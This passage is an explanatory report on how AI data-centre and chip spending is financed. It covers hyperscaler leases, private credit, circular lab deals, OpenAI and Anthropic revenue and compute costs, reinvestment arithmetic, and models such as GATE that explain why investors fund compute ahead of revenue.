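A hyperscaler can also have another company build the data centre and then rent it. This usually works as follows:

1. A developer secures land and electricity, and the hyperscaler signs a lease before the building exists.
2. The developer borrows against the promised rent. Lenders base the size of the loan on the lease, and the bond's credit rating is in substance a rating of the lease, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains.
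3. The developer builds the data centre, which can take two or three years.
4. The hyperscaler takes over the site and starts paying rent, which the developer uses to repay its lenders.

In July 2026 Meta signed data-centre leases worth $68 billion in future payments, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Under accounting rules, a company generally records a lease as a liability only when the building is ready for use. Until then, it discloses the future payments in the notes to its accounts, but they do not count as debt.

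In a July 2026 note, Moody's put the direct debt of the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave at about $460 billion and their lease commitments at $1.2 trillion, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet*. More than $820 billion of those commitments were for leases that had not begun. In February, Moody's had counted $662 billion of such leases for the five hyperscalers alone (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). In August, Reuters added up newer filings and found $1.09 trillion: $329 billion at Microsoft, $279 billion at Meta before its July leases, $260 billion at Oracle, $137 billion at Amazon and $85 billion at Alphabet. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses, offices and aircraft.

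These sums are not directly comparable with debt, because they add up payments over many years without discounting future payments. A lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 5% the company could cover it with about $10.4 billion set aside today. Even after discounting, the leases that have not begun would be larger than the direct debt in Moody's July note. The lease payments also mainly cover buildings and power equipment, so the money for chips still has to come from elsewhere.

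Leases can hide risk in another way. A hyperscaler may sign for only a few years, with options to renew, and give the owner a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the loss if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the hyperscaler leaves. If renewal is uncertain, the company's accounts may include only the short first period (Moody's Ratings, 2026), even though the guarantee protects the lenders for longer. For this reason, S&P adds some guarantees to a company's debt when it sets a credit rating, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*.

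Oracle has the most to lose if customers leave early. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that they may outlast its contracts with the customers who use the buildings. At the end of May its borrowings were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 5.7 times if the leases already on its books are included. S&P rates Oracle BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, with a negative outlook. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA, and can carry a larger set of leases with less risk.

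### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Private credit is money that investment funds lend directly to borrowers, outside the public bond market. In AI, it often goes to a separate company that exists only to own one project. That company buys the equipment, rents it out and uses the rent to repay the lenders. AI XPV Platform leases TPU racks to Anthropic this way, which keeps the loan off Anthropic's books. Lenders to such a company usually have no claim on its customer's other assets, so they depend on the lease, the equipment and any guarantees.

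Private lenders used to concentrate on buildings but now also finance land, power and chips, according to Moody's, as reported in The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. Many private loans, to AI companies and others, fall due between 2027 and 2029, and weaker borrowers may struggle to replace them if interest rates are higher by then. Moody's also notes in *Power without delivery* that a finished data centre may sit idle, earning no rent, while it waits for a power connection. A strong tenant with a long lease greatly reduces this risk, because it can keep paying even if the project earns less than it hoped.

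A cloud company can borrow against its chips and its customers' contracts, and the lender can take the chips if the company stops paying. Chips are worse security than buildings because they lose value quickly. Nvidia's B200 costs about 42% less than an H100 for the same computing capacity. If buyers paid only for peak computing capacity, the B200's arrival would cut the value of even an unused H100 by about 42%. The H100 would then be worth less than a loan for 80% of its purchase price, unless the customer's payments had already repaid much of the loan.

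CoreWeave has grown with this kind of borrowing. Moody's rates it Ba3, three steps below investment grade, and says it relies on complex private debt to finance its chips. In November 2026, one of its bonds, which pays 9.625% interest on its face value, was trading at 74.9% of that value, so a buyer would earn almost 13% a year in interest alone. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 13% of the insured amount per year, compared with 3.6% for Oracle's. A company that borrows at such rates has to earn a lot from each chip, and expansion on borrowed money could stop even while customers still want more compute.

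### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a chip supplier or cloud company invests in an AI lab, and the lab spends some of that money on purchases from the same company. Amazon, for instance, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Moody's July note describes hyperscalers that invest billions in labs, which then spend heavily on those hyperscalers' cloud services.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the company's computing services. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the services cost $6 billion to supply, it reports $4 billion of profit. Investors may take those sales as evidence of demand and lend the company money for more data centres. Critics worry that demand looks larger than it is, and that building will fall sharply when the investments stop.

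Defenders can reply that this is ordinary supplier finance. Makers of expensive equipment often help customers pay for it, because they understand the product and gain a sale that would otherwise come later or not at all. The lab uses the computing and sells the results to its own customers. The supplier also receives shares in the lab, which may become valuable. Moody's accepts part of this case, saying that strong demand for computing and long-term contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars give the hyperscalers predictable revenue, according to NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！*.

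The contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because much of their value comes from the same labs. S&P Global's December update finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future sales. About $998 billion of that, or 40%, comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money. However, the size of these contracts counts against the claim that the sales are mostly circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab that has promised to buy $50 billion of computing, the investment can pay for at most a fifth of the purchases. The hyperscalers have invested far less than $998 billion in the two labs, so most of the money would have to come from the labs' customers or other investors.

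Circular deals probably inflate reported demand somewhat, but the larger risk is that the labs cannot pay what they have promised. A cloud company that has invested in a lab would then lose both its customer and much of its investment, and could be left with data centres it still has to pay for. A supplier with many unrelated customers could more easily survive losing one. Moody's warned in October 2026 that companies which invest in, lend to and buy from one another could weaken together in a downturn.

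A circular deal adds to the compute supply as long as the cloud company spends the money on hardware. In the example, the cloud company's $10 billion returns to it through the lab and can buy at most $10 billion of new hardware. That purchase counts as speculative capital, not reinvestment.

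## How much new compute can AI revenue pay for?

So far, AI revenue can pay for only a small part of the compute that companies are building. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably earn about $90 billion in combined revenue in 2026, about 12% of the $772 billion that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend on capex that year. The labs also have to pay for staff, partners and electricity. Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute bill, while OpenAI plans to spend more on compute in 2026 than it earns.

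### The newest revenue figures

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It earned $17 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from anonymous sources. They put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

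| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in its prospectus, which US rules require an auditor to check |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Company-stated |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed sources |
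| OpenAI, run rate at end of November 2026 | about $50 billion a year | Press report |
| Microsoft's AI business, earlier in 2026 | over $37 billion a year | Company-stated |

Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Sales through the three cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about 17% of its revenue. Subtracting 17% from its third-quarter revenue would leave about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

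Microsoft's figure overlaps with the labs' revenue, so the rows cannot simply be added together.

### Why a run rate overstates a year's revenue

A run rate, or annualised revenue, takes recent sales, often a single month's, and scales them up to a full year. When sales are growing fast, the earlier months of the year brought in much less than the last one. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g during the year, then:

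revenue for the year = final run rate × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

If a company's sales double over the year, its revenue for that year is 72% of its year-end run rate. The share falls to 61% if sales triple and 39% if they grow tenfold.

Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is 51% of the run rate. Steady tenfold growth over the year would have given 39%, so Anthropic's sales must have grown faster earlier in the year.

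The difference between run rate and annual revenue is still large in 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Assuming the run rate is October's revenue times twelve, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $53.5 billion if sales stopped growing after October, and about $56 billion if the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month.

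OpenAI's run rate is harder to interpret. The company told investors that it ended September at about $50 billion a year, or $4.2 billion a month. Its revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, so July and August would have brought in only about $2.9 billion each. Either sales jumped in September, or OpenAI based the run rate on a few unusually good weeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its internal projections. If that run rate holds through December, OpenAI's 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion.

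### Where a dollar of revenue goes

The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus to show how the lab spent its money in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. The training figure is an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the "everything else" row is the rest of Anthropic's operating costs.

| Use of the money | Amount | Cents per dollar of revenue |
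|---|---|---|
| Compute for paying customers | $2.4 billion | 15 |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | $3.2 billion | 20 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion | 36 |
| Staff and everything else | about $5.5 billion | 34 |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion | −4 |

The cents add up to 101 because of rounding. The sales row also includes compute for people who use Claude for free, which cost at most $640 million. In total, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, or 55 cents of each dollar. Serving paying customers took 15 cents, down from 88 cents a year earlier. A lab that stopped training new models could therefore look very profitable until competitors with better models took its customers.

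Anthropic collected more cash than it spent, despite its operating loss. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent $482 million on capex, which left about $3.45 billion, or 21 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The gap between the loss and the cash comes partly from stock-based pay, which is an expense but uses no cash, and partly from more than $1 billion in interest on Anthropic's savings (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). Those savings came mostly from investors, so the interest is not AI revenue.

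Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter, reaching about $10 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Half of the bill was for capacity secured through short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it pays much more for compute at short notice. It made an operating loss of $567 million, though that was after $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

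OpenAI's position is much weaker. Dina reports that, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. This means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter, though its loss still grew by $0.8 billion.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Revenue of $35 billion would cover 70% of that if OpenAI spent nothing on staff, partners or anything else. Investors have to provide the rest, so speculative capital funds part of OpenAI's compute budget.

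### Whether Anthropic can pay for what it has ordered

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. The payments run over many years, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

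Anthropic's costs other than compute were about 27 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. At October's revenue run rate of $81 billion, that would leave about $59 billion a year for compute, $44 billion less than those five deals would cost.

Anthropic could cover that shortfall of $44 billion a year for more than five years if it had no other large bills. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised another $107.3 billion when it went public. Suppliers and other technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, provided $26 billion of the new money, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*.

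Anthropic could also reduce the bill by ending its deal with SpaceXAI. The deal costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, and from early 2027 Anthropic can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Cancelling would remove most of the shortfall, but Anthropic would lose the compute. It cannot easily leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it owes them minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

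Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, and five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got only fivefold. Anthropic would then earn only half the revenue it needed to justify the compute it had bought.

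### From revenue to gigawatts

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, renting a gigawatt for a year cost roughly $13 billion.

At that price, if Anthropic spent 58 cents of each new dollar on compute, it could rent a little under half a gigawatt with the $10 billion it added to its run rate in October. Somebody would first have to build that capacity, which would cost about $23 billion at Jensen Huang's upper figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. That is roughly four years of the rent Anthropic could pay. Lenders can therefore have reason to finance such a project long before the new revenue could cover the cost of construction.

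### The reinvestment equation

A simple equation can show how fast AI revenue alone could expand the compute stock. It treats labs and the owners of their chips as one business, because a lab's rent adds compute only when the owner spends some of it on new hardware. Let K be the value of all compute capital, meaning chips, buildings and power equipment, at the price their owners paid. Four numbers then determine its growth:

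- y is the AI revenue that each dollar of compute capital earns in a year.
- s is the share of that revenue that companies spend on new compute capital, after they have paid for staff, electricity, partners and lenders.
- d is the fraction of the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- e is the speculative capital spent on compute in a year, per dollar of existing capital.

In one year, companies reinvest s × y × K, lose d × K and add e × K of speculative capital. Dividing the total change by K gives:

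growth of compute capital = s × y − d + e

To illustrate with made-up values, suppose companies own $100 billion of compute capital, y is 0.30, s is 0.60 and d is 0.20. The capital earns $30 billion, and companies reinvest $18 billion of that. But $20 billion of equipment wears out, so the stock shrinks by $2 billion, or 2%. If speculative capital adds $50 billion, the stock instead grows by $48 billion, or 48%.

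| Case | y | e | Growth of compute capital in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | 0.30 | 0 | −2% |
| Revenue and speculative capital | 0.30 | 0.50 | 48% |
| Revenue alone, y doubled | 0.60 | 0 | 16% |
| Revenue and speculative capital, y doubled | 0.60 | 0.50 | 66% |

Revenue alone keeps the stock constant when s × y equals d, which with these values requires each dollar of capital to earn about 33 cents a year. Near that point, a small change in s, y or d determines whether the stock grows or shrinks. Growing the stock by 48% a year without speculative capital would require each dollar of capital to earn $1.13 a year.

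A value of 0.30 for y looks plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they earned $27 billion in the third quarter and spent about $22 billion on compute, assuming OpenAI spent a quarter of its yearly compute budget in those three months. They therefore earned about $1.20 per dollar of compute rent. If a year's rent is about a quarter of what the capacity cost to build, they earn about $0.30 a year per dollar of building cost, which gives a y of 0.30. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for OpenAI alone and 0.44 for Anthropic. All three values would be higher if a gigawatt of capacity costs less than $50 billion to build.

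The value of 0.60 for s is probably too high. Anthropic spends 55 to 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, but its suppliers spend part of that money on electricity, interest and staff, and can spend only the rest on new hardware.

Borrowing also reduces what companies can reinvest later. Suppose the $50 billion of speculative capital in the example is a loan, and companies repay the principal in five equal annual parts, plus 6% interest. In the second year, they have $148 billion of capital and earn $44.4 billion, but they owe lenders $13 billion. If they pay this out of the money they would have reinvested, and nobody lends them more, their capital stock shrinks by about 11% instead of 2%. Selling new shares doesn't reduce reinvestment in this way, because companies don't have to repay the money.

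The equation measures capital in dollars, but computing capacity can grow even when the dollar value falls. Suppose companies have bought $20 billion of chips in each of the past five years, each year's chips do 30% more computation per dollar than the last, and companies now retire the oldest chips. If they reinvest only $18 billion this year, the stock loses 2% of its dollar value but gains about 26% in computing capacity. So AI revenue alone could support moderate growth in compute, though much less than the recent tripling in a year.

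### Does revenue follow capability or the supply of compute?

How y changes in future depends on why AI revenue has grown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. As a formula:

growth in revenue = 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

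One extra point would raise revenue by about 17%, and five points would roughly double it. If models gained five points in a year while compute capital grew by 48%, y would rise by about 45%, from 0.30 to 0.44. Revenue alone would then be enough to expand the stock of compute capital.

There is good reason to expect more capable models to bring in more revenue. A model that can complete a whole programming task is worth much more to a company than one that suggests a few lines, and Anthropic grew fastest as its coding tool became popular. But capability, revenue and compute all rose quickly over the same few years, so we can't tell from this pattern which of them caused the others.

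The rule also fits poorly when applied to individual companies. Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's rose almost threefold. Under the rule, those increases would correspond to gains of 16 points and about 7 points. The two companies' models compete closely, so a difference in capability probably cannot explain the gap in growth. Their combined revenue rose about 5.6-fold, equivalent to 11 points. Combining them removes the effect of customers switching between the two, so the rule is more credible for the whole industry than for one lab.

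Customers also seem to respond to how a model compares with its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were less competitive in practice. If revenue depends on being ahead, a lab can lose sales even while its models improve.

Competition can also pass the benefits of better models on to customers. OpenAI regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts, and lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If so, customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

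The alternative explanation is that labs could sell more if they had more compute. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Its willingness to pay a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity supports that claim, since a lab with idle chips would not do this. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

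But a shortage of compute cannot explain most of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If each dollar of compute had kept earning $0.40, Anthropic's revenue in that last quarter would have been less than a fifth of what it was. More capable models, more efficient software and fuller use of its chips could all have contributed, but the published figures do not separate their effects. OpenAI's results support the same conclusion, because it has a larger compute budget than Anthropic but lower revenue.

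In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70. This drop would be expected if a lab buys expensive capacity to avoid turning customers away. Each extra chip didn't necessarily earn less, because the price of compute also rose.

Labs can also partly control how tight the shortage is. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Moving another 10% of the total from research to customers would have increased the capacity to serve them by more than a third. But that would have left less compute for training the models Anthropic needs to sell next year, so it may have preferred to leave some demand unmet.

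Capability probably determines most of what customers are willing to pay for, while compute limits how much of it a lab can sell in a given quarter. If customers are waiting for capacity during a rapid build-out, new chips will earn revenue quickly and y will hold steady as the stock grows. Once that demand is met, adding chips without better models would lower y, and companies would need more speculative capital to keep growing at the same rate.

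## Why do investors pay for compute before the revenue exists?

Data centres take years to build, and investors pay early because they expect AI to earn far more by the time the data centres open than it does today. They do not have to think success is likely, as long as the possible profits are large enough to make up for the chance of a loss. Some companies also build because they fear losing their existing business to a rival with more compute.

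### How much the chips have to earn

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, and it wants a return of 10% a year. If the chips bring in the same amount every year, the income it needs after electricity, staff and other running costs is:

income needed per year = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the chips' life in years. The example gives $26.4 billion a year. The table shows the result, in billions of dollars a year, for other chip lives and required returns.

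| Life of the chips | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 36.7 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| 5 years | 23.1 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| 7 years | 17.3 | 20.5 | 24.0 |

To return 10% a year, chips that last three years have to earn 52% more per year than chips that last five, while chips that last seven can earn 22% less.

Companies make different accounting assumptions about how long their servers last, which affect reported profit but not how much cash the chips must earn. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected these assumptions from company filings. Microsoft and Alphabet both raised theirs from four years to six around 2023, and each change added nearly $4 billion to a year's operating profit. Amazon moved to six years in 2024, then went back to five for some equipment a year later because AI technology was developing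 so quickly.

The assumption of equal income every year is optimistic. If new chips do 30% more computation per dollar each year, customers will pay correspondingly less to rent old ones. The $100 billion of chips would then have to earn about $40 billion in their first year, because they would earn only about $14 billion in their fifth.

The same formula gives a rough break-even point for the hyperscalers' spending in 2026. If 75% of their $772 billion in capex is for AI, their AI spending is $579 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computer equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the building and power supply make up the rest. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, the 2026 purchases need to earn about $125 billion a year after running costs to provide a 10% return. They need to earn $178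 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $102 billion if it lasts seven.

Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. If all labs did the same and were the only users of the new capacity, they would need at least $215 billion a year in revenue to cover $125 billion in compute costs. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion in late 2026, and they already need much of that to pay for older chips. Hyperscalers use some of the new chips in their own products, so the labs do not have to cover the whole amount.

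An investor can accept this gap even if the most likely outcome is a loss. Suppose the $100 billion of chips have an 80% chance of earning $15 billion a year and a 20% chance of earning $72 billion. The average is $26.4 billion a year, just enough to break even, although the investor will probably lose money. If the chance of the good outcome falls to 10%, the average drops to $20.7 billion and the purchase would lose money on average. A fairly small change in expectations can therefore stop a project even if current revenue hasn't changed.

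### The "$600 billion question" of 2024

*AI’s $600B Question*, published in 2024 by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, was the best-known early warning about this gap. It doubled Nvidia's expected yearly revenue, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result so that the companies buying the compute could earn a 50% gross margin. This put the AI revenue needed at $600 billion a year. Even with generous guesses for the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft, Meta and others, about $500 billion was missing. OpenAI had the largest AI revenue at the time, reportedly $3.4 billion a year.

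Since 2024, OpenAI's revenue run rate has risen almost 15-fold, to about $50 billion, and Anthropic's has reached $81 billion. Hyperscaler capex roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. Sequoia's method doubles the AI part of that capex to estimate the revenue needed to justify it, which gives about $1.2 trillion for 2026. The two labs' revenue covers about 11% of that, up from 0.6% in 2024, when the figure counted only OpenAI. Revenue has grown much faster than spending, but the gap in dollars has widened from about $600 billion to about $1 trillion, counting only the labs' revenue.

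Sequoia Capital's formula overstates the revenue needed while spending is growing quickly. It compares one year's purchases with one year's revenue, although the equipment will earn money for several years. The comparison is accurate only once companies spend about the same amount each year. Sequoia also expected competition between cloud companies to push the price of GPU time down towards the cost of running the chips. That has not happened so far, and rental prices rose in early 2026.

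### GATE: why a planner would spend trillions in advance

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year, before AI produces much. The five hyperscalers' 2026 capex is closer to 0.8% of world output.

In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than competing companies and lenders, decides how much the whole world consumes and how much it invests in data centres, chip factories, research and other capital. The planner aims to give a typical household the best possible lifetime of consumption. In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows from the start how much compute it will take to automate each share of the world's work.

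In the technical paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), more compute lets a planner train models that can do more kinds of task and run more copies of them as "digital workers". Their work raises output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more compute. *GATE* also assumes that expanding compute quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, which gives the planner a reason to start building early.

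The main reason for the huge early spending is the size of the potential payoff. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), and full automation could capture much of that value. If it captured half, reaching full automation in year 10 instead of year 11 would be worth an extra $25 trillion in year 10, or about $15 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. A planner who was certain of this payoff would accept many years of low returns to get it sooner.

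The model's numbers are much less believable than this mechanism. Under GATE's standard settings, optimal AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025 alone, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every task and can replace people without robots or other equipment. It also leaves out shortages of training data and does not represent power supply or chip-making capacity in detail. Epoch AI warns that the results are not its forecasts and can contain optimisation errors.

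Initial investment is much higher when the planner has perfect foresight. Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption alone made almost no difference, so most of the drop came from uncertainty. An uncertain planner invests less at first because it can train a larger model, see how many tasks it automates and then decide how much more to build.

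Even 15% is far above what anyone is spending. Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they admit the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems more likely to explain most of the difference. Real investors cannot collect the world's wages, because competition passes much of the benefit on to customers, and governments may tax or restrict what remains.

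The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that using a planner does not in itself invalidate the model. If markets worked well enough, they would reach the planner's solution, apart from the side effects of research. But he would add to the model taxes, subsidies and other forces that push private investment away from the planner's choice. These forces could also raise investment, since companies may overspend now to improve their chance of a monopoly later.

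### What planned spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter start from the spending and work out what companies must believe to justify it. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector occasionally has a boom, a sudden jump in productivity that makes each machine more valuable. Companies then want more machines, and in this model the capital they want rises by the same factor as productivity.

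The calculation needs only a few numbers. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and that spending only replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital before the boom. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If m is the factor by which productivity jumps, then:

total spending = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

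The first term replaces a year's worn-out equipment, the second expands the capital stock to its new size, and the third maintains the larger stock for three more years. Setting the total to 2,452 gives m = 2.69. Companies must therefore expect the AI sector to become about 2.7 times as productive. If it doesn't, the investments will lose money. The model uses a required return of 15%, but any constant return would give the same m.

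Nearly 45% of the $2,452 billion is estimated spending for 2027, and no company had published a formal budget for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2026, m would be about 2.4. The 2022 figure also includes Amazon's warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI. Removing them would make the original AI capital stock smaller and the implied boom larger.

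A jump of 2.7 would add about 5% to US output by 2030, or roughly $1.7 trillion a year. That is about 13 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the added output would also include gains inside existing businesses such as advertising. The model then allows up to two more booms of the same size, each with a 50% chance. One more would raise the total gain to 20% of output, and two would raise it to 58%.

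The chance of another boom is enough to justify building more before anyone knows whether the boom will come. In the model, companies want $1,669 billion of capital after the first boom. If they see a 50% chance of another boom the next year, they want $2,966 billion, even though their current productivity is the same.

Wachter and Wachter say that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. They start from this premise and do not calculate how likely bankruptcy is. They also say that if managers have overestimated the boom, the investments will lose value and some companies may fail to pay interest on their debts. The danger differs greatly between companies. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, Amazon's spending required productivity to double, while Oracle's required a sixfold increase.

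The method shows what managers would have to believe if they were investing only for profit, but not whether those beliefs are correct. If they are also spending for other reasons, it overstates their optimism.

### Rivalry, cheap capital and state support

Fear of falling behind can make companies collectively spend more than they can earn back. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will earn the winner $1 trillion in profits. If each thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning, each can justify spending $200 billion, for a total of $1 trillion. If each puts its chance at 30%, the total rises to $1.5 trillion. Wachter and Wachter accept that the AI build-out has features of such a race.

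A company may also build compute to protect its existing revenue, which could be sensible even if the chips produce no new AI revenue. Alphabet earned $82 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026. If AI assistants threatened a tenth of its advertising revenue, about $33 billion a year would be at stake. Keeping that revenue could justify spending up to about $124 billion on chips that last five years, assuming a 10% return and ignoring the other costs of the advertising business.

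Cheap capital lowers the revenue an investment needs to break even, but much more for buildings than for chips. If the required return rises from 5% to 13%, $100 billion of five-year chips must earn 23% more per year, while $100 billion of 20-year buildings must earn 77% more. The effect on chips is smaller because most of their required earnings go to recovering their price before they become obsolete. Low interest rates therefore explain chip purchases only weakly, and data centre construction better.

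Borrowing also limits how much the owner can lose. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of data-centre buildings and their power supply. An owner who puts in $25 million and borrows $75 million keeps all the profit left after paying the lenders. If the project fails and the lenders have no claim on the owner's other assets, the owner loses only the $25 million. Owners therefore find risky projects more attractive than they would if they paid the full cost themselves.

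High share prices also help, because a company raises more money from each new share it sells. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), observed that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing in debt markets. Shareholders have more reason than lenders to pay for a small chance of enormous profits, because lenders receive no more than the agreed payments.

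Many US states and local governments also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt AI campus needs about $5.6 billion of equipment, so an exemption from a 6% tax would save about $340 million. The evidence he cites shows that these subsidies affect where companies build, but a saving of this size is probably too small to explain how much they build.

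### What earlier booms left behind

Investors have paid for infrastructure ahead of demand many times before. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the planned US data-centre build-out with four earlier ones.

| Build-out | Period | Average yearly investment as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
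| AI data centres | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The last row is based on developers completing as much as 200 gigawatts of announced and planned capacity, while the other rows show actual spending. If developers built half of that capacity, the AI figure would be 1.4%, lower than the figures for railways and highways.

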